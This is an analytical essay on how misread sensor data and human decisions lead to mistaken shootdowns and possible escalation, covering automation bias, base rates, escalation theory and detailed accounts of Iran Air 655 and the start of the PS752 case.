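# Misread sensor data, human decisions and inadvertent escalation: from Iran Air 655 to AI-processed intelligence

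## How a sensor reading becomes a decision to fire

The crews of warships, air-defence batteries and missile-warning centres rarely see the objects they may have to shoot at. An officer must judge from radar echoes, radio replies and computer displays whether a distant object is an airliner, a friendly jet or an attack. An identification error is a wrong judgement of what an object is or what it is doing. In 1988, such an error led an American cruiser to shoot down Iran Air 655, an airliner, killing everyone aboard. During the Cold War, false warnings of missile attack could have led to a mistake on a vastly larger scale.

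Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data and pick out possible targets, largely for speed. Researchers disagree about whether this will make identification errors rarer or more common, and whether the next error will remain a single disaster or draw two states into a wider conflict. The answers to both questions depend on how a sensor reading leads to a decision to fire.

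### From detection to shot

In a hypothetical crisis, a cargo plane with a broken radio transponder leaves a coastal airfield and turns towards a destroyer patrolling offshore.

The ship's radar detects a plane by sending out pulses and picking up an echo. Detection can fail because the radar misses the plane, or because the echo comes from a storm, a flock of birds or the surface of the sea. In August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin defended themselves for hours against North Vietnamese attacks that never took place. The United States bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities in response. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study of escalation that the research institute RAND wrote for the US Air Force, lists the episode among its examples.

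Next the ship's combat system joins successive echoes into a track, its record of one detected object, with a number, position, course, speed and height. Two aircraft flying close together may end up as one track, or two ships may give the same aircraft different numbers. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a setting in Aegis, the US Navy's radar and computer system for tracking and engaging aircraft and missiles, that removes tracks from the display if they match preset criteria for clutter, such as weather. Operators need this because a cluttered screen is dangerous too, but the setting would presumably also hide a real aircraft that matched the criteria.

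Next, an operator or the computer identifies the track as friend, unknown or hostile. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis and the US Army's Patriot missile system both rely on much the same evidence: the object's position, its speed, the electronic signals it gives off, and its response to "identification friend or foe" (IFF). IFF is a radio system that sends a query to an aircraft's transponder and reads the coded reply.

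A correct military reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is poor evidence that it is an enemy. A friendly or civilian aircraft may have a dead transponder or the wrong code, or the ship's own equipment may be at fault. A 1991 Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote acknowledges this problem and advises sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not answer. If time is short, though, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", an assumption that could lead a crew to shoot down the cargo plane in the example.

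The crew then reports the label to the person who can order a shot. Reports are short and crews make them under stress, so they may leave out qualifications, and "unknown, closing, no reply" can become "probably hostile". A report can also be wrong, as in 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser reported that the climbing airliner was descending.

The captain decides based on that report, the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when force is allowed), any intelligence warnings, and whatever else is happening around the ship. The captain may still have time to radio the plane, turn away or wait. How dangerous waiting seems depends on how close the plane is and what the captain thinks it is.

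A missile takes some seconds to reach its target, so a little time remains even after firing. New evidence in those seconds helps only if someone is still looking for it and has a way to abort.

An early error is hard to correct later because each person in the chain receives less information than the one before. The radar operator can look at the echo, while the captain mostly hears a label for the contact and the tone of voice in which it is reported.

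### The person in the loop

A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must decide to use it before it engages a target. Many defensive weapons can work with or without a human in the loop. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by an American advocacy group, points out that Aegis, Patriot, the Phalanx gun that protects ships at close range and some loitering munitions can all select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions. In one setting on Aegis and Patriot, the computer identifies threatening tracks and a person must order the engagement. In another, the computer fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless a person stops it.

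The Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how little protection a required human decision can provide. Patriot batteries misclassified coalition aircraft on two occasions, and three people died. In a third incident, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of these incidents the system was in the setting that needs a human order, and a person confirmed an engagement on a wrongly identified track. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said the training stressed rote drills over judgement. The system had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews a reason to trust it. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who led the effort to improve operators' vigilance after the incidents, attributes them to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

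The human part of that mix is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Psychologists call following a wrong instruction an error of commission, and failing to act because no alert came an error of omission. The Patriot crews made errors of commission. Operators can also disregard a machine that is right, so telling crews to be more sceptical reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the machine errs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that there is still little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings.

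Most of the AI now entering this chain is used well before the decision to fire. Decision-support systems sort, summarise or recommend, but leave the decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on decision trees that experts built by hand. Newer ones learn patterns from data. The paper places decision-support systems in the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a model of combat decisions by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. The software collects and interprets information, and may then rank the options. Wood and colleagues also insist on distinguishing between software that processes intelligence, software that nominates targets, and weapons that engage on their own, because an objection to one may not hold for the others.

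Wood and colleagues' example of intelligence processing is MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media into one picture, a process known as sensor fusion. Image-recognition models find vehicles and buildings in images, and language models search text. Users can set rules for automatic alerts or ask questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues take this description largely from Palantir, and they warn that journalists often repeat the company's marketing uncritically.

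Fusion can help. A second sensor might show that the silent aircraft has the shape of a cargo plane. But fusion also moves the commander further from the raw evidence. A commander who receives "hostile aircraft, high confidence" cannot easily tell whether three sensors agreed or the system counted one bad reading three times.

Misread sensor data poses a different danger from a flash war, a feared conflict in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares flash wars with flash crashes in financial markets, where trading programs set each other off. In the cases that matter here, someone had the time and authority to intervene, but fired or came close to firing because the picture was wrong. Putting a person back in the loop, the usual remedy for a flash war, doesn't help if that person believes a false picture. The two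 dangers overlap when automation shortens the time for a decision, because it also shortens the time for checking. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that escalation can come out of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond, without any AI deciding to start a conflict.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the destroyer's computer labels the cargo plane hostile. The captain wants to know how likely it is that the label is right. Test results usually answer another question, namely how often the computer says "hostile" when the object really is hostile. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects the two. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B:

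P(hostile | alarm) = P(alarm | hostile) × P(hostile) ÷ [P(alarm | hostile) × P(hostile) + P(alarm | harmless) × P(harmless)]

P(hostile) is the base rate, the share of objects the system examines that are real threats. People tend to leave it out, though it can matter more than the quality of the system.

When hostile tracks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the system classifies 99% of tracks correctly. Suppose 1 track in 10,000 is hostile, and the system flags 99% of hostile tracks but also 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million tracks, it flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct.

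| Share of tracks that are hostile | Harmless tracks mislabelled | True alarms per million tracks | False alarms per million tracks | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 99,000 | 9,000 | about 92% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold would be a large engineering achievement, but about ten in eleven alarms would still be false. If the original system were used where 1 track in 10 is hostile, about 92% of its alarms would be correct.

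The same rule describes a captain's reasoning, except that the captain's own belief about how likely an attack is serves as the base rate. The odds after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely that evidence is from a hostile object than from a harmless one. Suppose a missing IFF reply is four times more likely from an attacker than from a civilian plane, which makes it fairly weak evidence. A crew that thinks an attack is as likely as not starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 4 to 1, or 80% certainty. But if the true base rate is 1 in 10,000, the real chance of an attack is about 1 in 2,500.

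This crew began with a wrong expectation, and weak evidence was enough to lead them to the wrong conclusion, although nobody misread a display or reasoned badly. Another weak cue would raise their estimate above 90%, even if it came from the same faulty source as the earlier one. In that case the increase would be unjustified, because multiplying the odds again is valid only when the cues are independent.

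A ship in a gunfight faces more attackers than one on a quiet patrol, so its captain should not assume peacetime odds, but no instrument measures how much the odds have changed. The decision to fire also depends on how the captain weighs the two possible mistakes. A captain who thinks losing the ship would be nine times worse than destroying a harmless aircraft should, on a calculation of expected harm, fire at anything with more than a 10% chance of being hostile. Most of the objects destroyed near that threshold would be harmless. Mistaken shots are therefore harder to prevent through training, because they can follow from a defensible rule as well as from a blunder.

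### Kinds of escalation

What happens after the shot depends on how other people interpret it. RAND defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The two sides may disagree on where these thresholds lie because they depend on perception. In 1995, NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for a strike in Bosnia for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of such missiles as a major escalation.

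RAND distinguishes between deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. In deliberate escalation, a state crosses a threshold more or less knowingly because it expects to gain, as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. In inadvertent escalation, an actor takes a deliberate step but does not foresee how serious the other side will consider it. In 1950, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after their leaders had dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, which it then did. Accidental escalation results from an act that leaders did not intend. German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, British aircraft raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities.

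The idea of inadvertent escalation owes most to the political scientist Barry Posen. He warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) that a conventional war could push leaders towards decisions "they neither intend nor wish to make", and developed the argument at length in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992). In a European war, NATO would attack Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines for ordinary military reasons. Even if neither side misidentified anything, Moscow would be partly blinded and losing the weapons it counted on for retaliation, so it might fear an American nuclear first strike and consider using its own weapons while it still had them.

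*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) takes three causes of inadvertent escalation from Posen and applies them to AI. They are the security dilemma, in which a state's defensive measures look threatening to its rival; the confusion of war; and military doctrines that favour attack. Johnson expects AI to make all three worse, partly by flooding leaders with information while cutting the time they have to absorb it. The argument is theoretical and does not measure the risk.

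Studies differ on whether a person's mistaken shot counts as accidental or inadvertent escalation. RAND's 2008 study counts an attack on the wrong target "due to its misidentification" as accidental, but says that a state's retaliation after a false report of attack resembles accidental escalation only in some ways. RAND's later *Understanding Escalation* reserves "accidental" for true accidents, such as two aircraft colliding, and describes inadvertent escalation as the result of an action that someone chose. A captain who fires at a misidentified airliner has chosen to fire, so under this wording the case is closer to "inadvertent". *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also classifies misidentification by autonomous systems as inadvertent escalation.

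Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whose intention counts. The captain meant to shoot, but the government did not mean to destroy an airliner. Judged by what leaders intended, a mistaken shot that makes a conflict grow is accidental escalation. This reading is more useful because it points to the right remedies. Deterrence works on deliberate escalation, but states have to learn what their rivals fear to prevent inadvertent escalation. Training, equipment and rules of engagement can reduce accidents, which mostly start at the front line. One crisis may need all three remedies, since a mistaken shot can provoke a deliberate reprisal, which may cross a threshold that the retaliating state never noticed.

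### Whether the error spreads

The risk that an identification error will widen a conflict is the probability of an error multiplied by the probability that an error, once made, leads to escalation. Writers often conflate these two probabilities. If a navy halves its error rate while its rival becomes twice as likely to retaliate for each error, the risk of escalation is unchanged, although the navy has spared some lives.

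"Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war," the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). The remedy therefore includes constraining decisions as well as preventing accidents. A false alarm is dangerous when a country believes that whoever waits will lose. Schelling's example was keeping some nuclear bombers in the air at all times. Even if this causes more accidents than keeping them on the ground, it may make accidental war less likely, because a country whose bombers cannot be destroyed on their runways has less need to react at once to an ambiguous warning. Its rival, knowing this, can be calmer too.

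History gives some support to the view that most incidents stop short of war. *Wars are not accidents* (Lin-Greenberg, 2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. American leaders did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Iran's large drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 did not start a full-scale war between them at the time. Both cases show restraint after a provocation, but neither attacker mistook its target, so they don't show how often errors happen. Restraint sometimes fails, as it did over London in 1940 and in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, although in both cases a war or an armed confrontation was already under way.

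A government that has made a mistake can explain and apologise, which should help, but its opponent may be unwilling to listen. According to RAND's later study, the opponent will more likely than not presume that an escalatory step was deliberate, especially in a war or an intense crisis. Crews also expect attack in a crisis and are convinced by weak evidence, so the chance of a mistaken attack and the chance that the opponent will think it deliberate tend to rise together. Schelling wanted each side to have a quick way of telling the other that an accident had happened and asking it to "sit still until the dust settles".

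## Iran Air 655, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The Airbus was on a short scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast, to Dubai. The cruiser's officers thought it was an F-14, a fighter that the United States had supplied to Iran before the 1979 revolution.

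Few identification errors are as well documented. The ship's Aegis tapes recorded what the radar measured and which buttons most of the operators pressed, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators could compare the crew's memories with the data. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains their findings and the comments of the senior officers who reviewed them. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, gives much the same account in *The Fog of War* but explains the crew's central mistake differently.

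### A gunfight in the strait

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both attacked merchant ships in the Gulf. In 1987 the United States began escorting Kuwaiti tankers. That May an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake. American commanders then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be fired on before shooting. In April 1988 American and Iranian forces fought a one-day battle in the waters where the airliner would later fall.

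The Vincennes arrived in late May with a crew that had never seen combat. They had intelligence reports that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, was adapting aircraft to attack ships and might strike over the 4 July holiday weekend. According to Cox, nobody had evidence that the F-14s carried anti-ship missiles, only an assessment that they could. Crews had standing instructions to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Bandar Abbas served both airliners and fighters, so airliners started with that label too.

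At about 9:45 Iranian time, half an hour ahead of the ship's clocks, an Iranian gunboat fired near the cruiser's helicopter. Cox thinks the burst was probably a warning. Captain Will Rogers headed for the boats at high speed and crossed into Iranian waters with a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery. He asked his superiors for permission to fire, received it, and opened fire at 10:13.

The battle was still going on when the airliner appeared. One of the cruiser's two main guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, the darkened room where the crew directed the fight.

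### Seven minutes

Flight 655 took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late. The cruiser's radar picked it up almost at once, 47 nautical miles away, and an operator gave it the standard "assumed enemy" label. The identification supervisor looked for the flight in the airline timetable but did not find it, which Cox blames on the delay, the dark room and confusion over time zones.

At 10:19, the crew began broadcasting warnings, first on a military distress frequency and then on the civilian one as well. Counts of the warnings range from nine to twelve. Captain Mohsen Rezaian, who was busy with the climb and talking to air traffic control, never answered, and nobody knows whether he heard them.

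At 10:20, the identification supervisor reported an IFF reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Crew members repeated "F-14" over the internal voice circuits, and an operator gave the track that label on the large screen.

At 10:21, Rogers' air-warfare adviser told headquarters that the cruiser would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The task force commander agreed but ordered a warning first. He had no live data to check the identification against. At about this time, an officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

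At 10:22, the aircraft passed the 20-mile mark. Rogers held his fire because the ship had not detected the radar emissions that a fighter might give off.

**10:23.** At about 15 miles, the petty officer who coordinated the air tracks began reporting that the aircraft was losing height.

Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. The officer who had to select the weapon had been pressing the wrong button, and another operator had asked for a guidance radar more than twenty times. The missiles launched 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key and hit the airliner 21 seconds later, 8 miles from the ship.

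The aircraft had been in the air for about seven minutes. Rogers had known of it as a possible threat for less than four minutes, and for most of that time he was focused on the gunboats.

### The recorded flight and the reported one

The crew's reports and later testimony described a different flight from the one on the tapes.

| | Tapes | Crew's reports and testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Height around launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | about 7,800 feet, descending |
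| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Path | inside the air corridor, about 3 miles from its centre | leaving the route for an attack position |

Airliners use transponder Mode III, though military aircraft can use it too. The tapes show the airliner sending code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment.

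Some of the crew read the aircraft's altitude correctly. The operators who radioed warnings to the pilot from the cruiser gave it as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, which described a climb. Others in the same room came to believe that the aircraft was diving.

Several witnesses remembered a reading of 7,800 feet, but it probably dates from after the launch. Investigators matched it to the height of the wreckage about half a minute after the missiles struck. The witnesses had apparently remembered a real reading as earlier than it was, so their testimony is weak evidence of what they saw before the launch. Someone may still have reported a descent. Several people remembered hearing such reports, the first of which probably came 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire.

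### What the displays left to the crew

Four large screens in front of the senior officers showed each track as a symbol, with a line for its course and speed, but could not show altitude as it changed. To find the altitude, someone had to select the track and read it from a list of numbers on a smaller console display. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare one reading with the next. Rogers did not normally use the smaller display himself and relied on people better trained to read it.

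The radar could not tell a large aircraft from a small one either. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The large screen also showed the air route as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. An airliner a few miles from the centre could seem to have left the route, particularly to Rogers, who believed that airliners kept to the middle.

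The military (Mode II) IFF reply probably came from another aircraft. The identification supervisor used a separate control box that received replies from one small area at a time. Selecting a track centered that area on the aircraft's position, but the area did not move with the aircraft. The supervisor left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft parked there could have answered the ship's query, and the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far along the surface. The main Aegis computer, which matched replies to tracks, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner. The operators had to notice for themselves that the two instruments disagreed.

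The civilian code should have made the crew doubt the fighter report. But Iranian military aircraft were known to send civilian codes as well as military ones, so after a single false military reply, the crew could attribute both replies to an F-14 and see the true civilian one as unimportant.

### The track that changed its number

Rogers offered an explanation for the reported descent that does not depend on anyone imagining it. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, sets it out from interviews with him:

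1. The cruiser's computer gave the airliner the track number 4474.
2. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, detected the same aircraft and reported it over the ships' shared data link as 4131.
3. The cruiser's computer matched the two reports, kept 4131 for the airliner and released 4474 for reuse. No alert told the operators.
4. Outside the Gulf, another American ship gave the number 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack jet, which was descending. A British warship, HMS Manchester, then passed this track to the Vincennes over the link.
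5. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number and answered that it was descending at about 450 knots.

The answer was correct for the A-6, which was about 110 miles away. Rogers, who didn't know that the number had changed, thought it described the aircraft approaching his ship.

Fogarty's team concluded that no mix-up of track numbers had occurred, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But the number at issue is 4474. According to the investigators' timeline, HMS Manchester reported track 4474 as a friendly aircraft at 10:21. A minute later, someone at a fire-control console on the Vincennes selected that track for five seconds. The system showed the track at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

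These figures resemble what the crew reported. The airliner never reached 400 knots, but the ship's message after the shooting gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots. One operator remembered the airliner being at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, but it was actually at about 8,400 feet. Anyone who mistook the A-6's altitude for the airliner's and then looked up the correct track would have seen an apparent drop of about 3,000 feet.

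Dotterway also found that, without the reading for 4474, height and distance in the recorded data have a correlation of −0.997, close to a perfect straight line. With it, the correlation is only −0.29. This confirms that 4474 was a different aircraft by then, but it can't show that anyone on the Vincennes acted on the wrong reading.

There are three problems with Rogers' account. The tapes show 4474 leaving the system 40 seconds after the five-second look-up, before the petty officer repeatedly reported a descent in the last half-minute. The exchange in step 5 depends on memory, because nobody recorded the internal voice circuit and the investigators could not recover what the captain and his two main advisers did at their consoles. Rogers also had an interest in an explanation in which his information was wrong through no fault of his own.

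Cox nevertheless accepts it, so the Navy's own history now contradicts the official investigation on this point. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, treats it only as one possible explanation. The mix-up may well have started the belief that the aircraft was diving, but something else must have sustained it while the consoles showed the correct numbers.

### Stress and scenario fulfilment

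Fogarty's team could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so they asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. The two specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed. Drawing on their advice, the investigators suggested scenario fulfilment as an explanation, in which people who already expect an attack distort new information to fit it.

They applied the idea mainly to the petty officer who reported the descent. Once he heard "F-14", he had no doubt that a fighter was approaching and ignoring the warnings. A fighter about to attack would be expected to dive and speed up. According to the investigators, he then distorted the data "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". He testified that he used every gap on the voice circuit to remind the senior officers of the aircraft, because he feared the gunboats were distracting them,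 and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

The captain's air-warfare adviser could have caught the error by looking at the console directly in front of him, which showed the correct height, but he passed on the report without checking. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he told the investigators. He said he had worked with these operators and found them reliable. Each person in the reporting chain trusted the previous one, and several people repeating the same report could sound like independent confirmation.

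Rogers' staffing made this worse. He had moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to the seat beside him as an adviser, which left an inexperienced officer to coordinate air defence. The adviser also had to speak to headquarters by radio. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that the change had effectively removed a double check, though he thought Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen this.

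Scenario fulfilment is a plausible explanation, but the investigators inferred it from testimony and could not test it. They also suggested a simpler explanation, that the petty officer read out distances and others heard them as heights, or that he confused the two himself. He remembered the aircraft being 10 miles away at 10,000 feet when the missiles left, which fits such a confusion. Dotterway argues that the investigators overrated stress and that the main failure was not telling two aircraft apart. These explanations are compatible, because a crew that already expects a dive is less likely to question a number that seems to show one.

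The expectation was partly reasonable, because Iranian fighters had flown during the April battle and this aircraft had taken off during another battle. But airlines had scheduled ten flights from Bandar Abbas that day, while the F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day, and Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986. Base rates therefore made an airliner more likely, although the timetable showed only one morning departure, which should have left almost half an hour earlier.

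The reviewing officers disagreed about whether the false altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that distance, and the track would still have been labelled "assumed hostile" without the F-14 report. If Crowe is right, better displays might not have saved the airliner, and the more important fault was the rule that a silent aircraft from Iran was hostile until proven otherwise. Yet Fogarty's team called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, so a correct report of a steady climb would at least have given Rogers a reason to hesitate.

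### The judgement that USS Sides kept to itself

Commander David Carlson, on USS Sides, had the same track and much the same data. By his account in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he saw that the aircraft was slow and climbing, had no fighter radar switched on, and did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it, which usually made Iranian military pilots turn for home. He also knew of no F-14 attack on a ship.

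Cox says that Carlson judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner. Carlson's own account and the investigation say only that he evaluated it as a "non-threat". Some of his crew had recognised the transponder code as that of a commercial flight. One of them remembered that he and a colleague had reported this to the ship's tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. Carlson said he learned of their identification only after the missiles had hit.

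Carlson, the frigate's captain, was astonished to hear Rogers announce that he would fire, but he did not object. He had read the situation correctly but began to doubt himself, partly because the cruiser Vincennes had the more powerful radar and an intelligence team: "He must know something I don't know." Rogers heard nothing to suggest that another captain disagreed.

This comparison is the best evidence that the available data could support the right answer, but it is not quite a fair test of the two captains. The aircraft was flying towards the Vincennes and would pass the Sides at a distance, and Carlson was not in a gunfight. He could wait with less risk of losing his own ship if he guessed wrong.

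### Why an airliner flew over a battle

Carlson also blamed Rogers for creating the situation. He wrote in a naval magazine in 1989 that restraint was not the cruiser's strong point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. Officers nearby had nicknamed it "Robo Cruiser". A month before the shootdown, Rogers had manoeuvred close to an Iranian frigate that was lawfully searching a merchant ship. The captain of the Sides at the time protested, and headquarters told the Vincennes to back off.

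On 3 July, the cruiser's helicopter flew closer to the gunboats than its orders allowed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the boats turned towards the American ships at 10:12, about two minutes after the cruiser entered Iranian waters and a minute after Rogers received permission to fire. Fogarty's team accepted Rogers' view that the approaching boats showed hostile intent, and crew members on both American ships reported small-arms fire.

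Rogers' aggressiveness helps explain why the ship was in a gunfight, why he was distracted and why his crew expected an air attack, but it explains less about his decision to fire on the aircraft. He let it come well inside the 20-mile line he had announced, and he acted on reports that a cautious captain might also have believed.

American officials put more of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner take off into the fighting. Crowe called Iran's actions the proximate cause. Iranian military authorities had warned the civilian control tower of fighting on earlier occasions, but they didn't do so that morning. However, the gunfire had started only four minutes before take-off. The 290 people on board would probably have lived if either side had managed to stop the flight or contact its pilot.

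The American ships couldn't easily listen to air traffic control, because each had only one radio for the civilian band and its crew kept it on the distress frequency. Changing the radio's preset channels could take an hour. A notice to airlines in September 1987 had told pilots to monitor the distress frequencies, but a pilot who did so still had to realise that a warning to an "Iranian F-14" was meant for him. The Navy later told the UN's civil aviation agency that only one message was unmistakably meant for Flight 655. USS Sides sent it about 40 seconds before the missile launch.

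Closing the route would have prevented this accident, but closing every similar one would have been a large undertaking. Eighteen air routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters, and more than a thousand airline flights crossed the region each week. Fogarty's team recommended redrawing the routes and, until that was done, having airliners climb to 25,000 feet before crossing the water. A navy that expects to fight under an air route presumably needs an arrangement like this before the fighting begins.

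### Whether the machine worked

The official investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had made the mistakes. The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from his computers. The sensors had correctly recorded the airliner's altitude, speed and civilian code, and several operators had read the data correctly.

Critics replied that accurate sensors are not enough if the person who needs a reading doesn't see it. Rogers could not see the aircraft's altitude on the screen he was using to fight the boats. The Department of Defense report itself recommended adding altitude to the large screens and finding a way to make the IFF listening area follow the selected track. Crowe wanted more work on the displays so that captains could separate vital information from the rest. These proposals fit poorly with the claim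 that the system was blameless. The Navy later funded research on decision aids.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, had complained that operational tests of Aegis lacked the stress training crews needed for combat. A naval officer told the newspaper that preparing for a huge war with the Soviet Union had not readied sailors for waters full of civilian traffic. Fogarty's team also wrote that naval weapons "often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate".

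When the first findings leaked, Time reported that some people in Washington suspected the Navy of blaming its sailors to protect Aegis, the system its carrier groups depended on. That suspicion proves nothing about the cause. The tapes are a stronger argument against the finding, because they show that the system had the correct information and a room full of trained people did not get it to the captain in time.

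### After the shootdown

The Iranian gunboats broke off the fight and went to search for survivors. In Washington, Crowe announced that the aircraft had been descending at 7,500 feet and about 520 miles per hour, figures that the tapes later contradicted. He also said the Vincennes had been in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. In ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a collection of diplomats' memories, one official describes a government in "full damage-control mode".

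In August the Pentagon released its report and announced that it would discipline nobody. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, Fogarty's team had proposed a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defences, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected it. Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. In 1992 ABC and Newsweek alleged that American forces had been ordered to provoke incidents with Iran to help Iraq (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Crowe angrily denied approving a cover-up, according to Time's *Sailing The Sea of Lies*.

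Iran regarded the shootdown as deliberate and took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996. *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iranian Civilian Plane* (Stewart, 2023) notes that the United States agreed to pay millions of dollars in compensation but never officially acknowledged wrongdoing. Cox says Iranians still consider the attack a war crime.

The shootdown does not seem to have widened the war. Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution on 18 July, fifteen days later, and the fighting with Iraq ended in August. Some historians think the shootdown contributed, because Iran's leaders took it as a sign that the United States was ready to join the war openly. Others give more weight to Iraq's battlefield victories and Iran's exhaustion. The timing fits both views, but Iran's position was getting worse before 3 July. American commanders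 had expected Iranian attacks that weekend partly because Iraq had just won a battle.

As RAND's work on escalation would predict, Iran believed the attack was deliberate, but this belief did not lead to a larger war with the United States. Iran's government might have responded differently if it had been winning its war with Iraq, or had thought it could hurt the American fleet without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

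## Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752, killing all 176 people aboard. The Boeing 737 had taken off for Kyiv less than three minutes earlier. According to Iran, the unit's radar gave a false direction for the aircraft, and the operator mistook it for a cruise missile and could not reach the officers who might have corrected the error. On the USS Vincennes in 1988, by contrast, the sensors measured Iran Air 655's height and speed correctly, but the crew misreported them.

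Most of what outsiders know comes from two governments. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) is a short factual report from July, which Iran followed with a final report in March 2021. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) is the work of a team of officials who checked Iran's claims against public evidence and classified intelligence. Iran's investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their remit, and the Canadian team could not examine the missile unit's recorders or question its crew.

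### An open airport during a military alert

On 3 January an American drone strike near Baghdad killed Major General Qassem Soleimani, a senior commander in Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Guards are a military force separate from the regular army, with their own air defences. At about 02:00 on 8 January, Tehran time, Iran retaliated by firing some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American and allied troops.

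Iran's commanders expected an American counterstrike and had moved mobile missile units to temporary positions around the capital. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led the Guards' aerospace force, later said that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire" and that the air-defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times and warned every unit. No American strike came, so these were false alarms.

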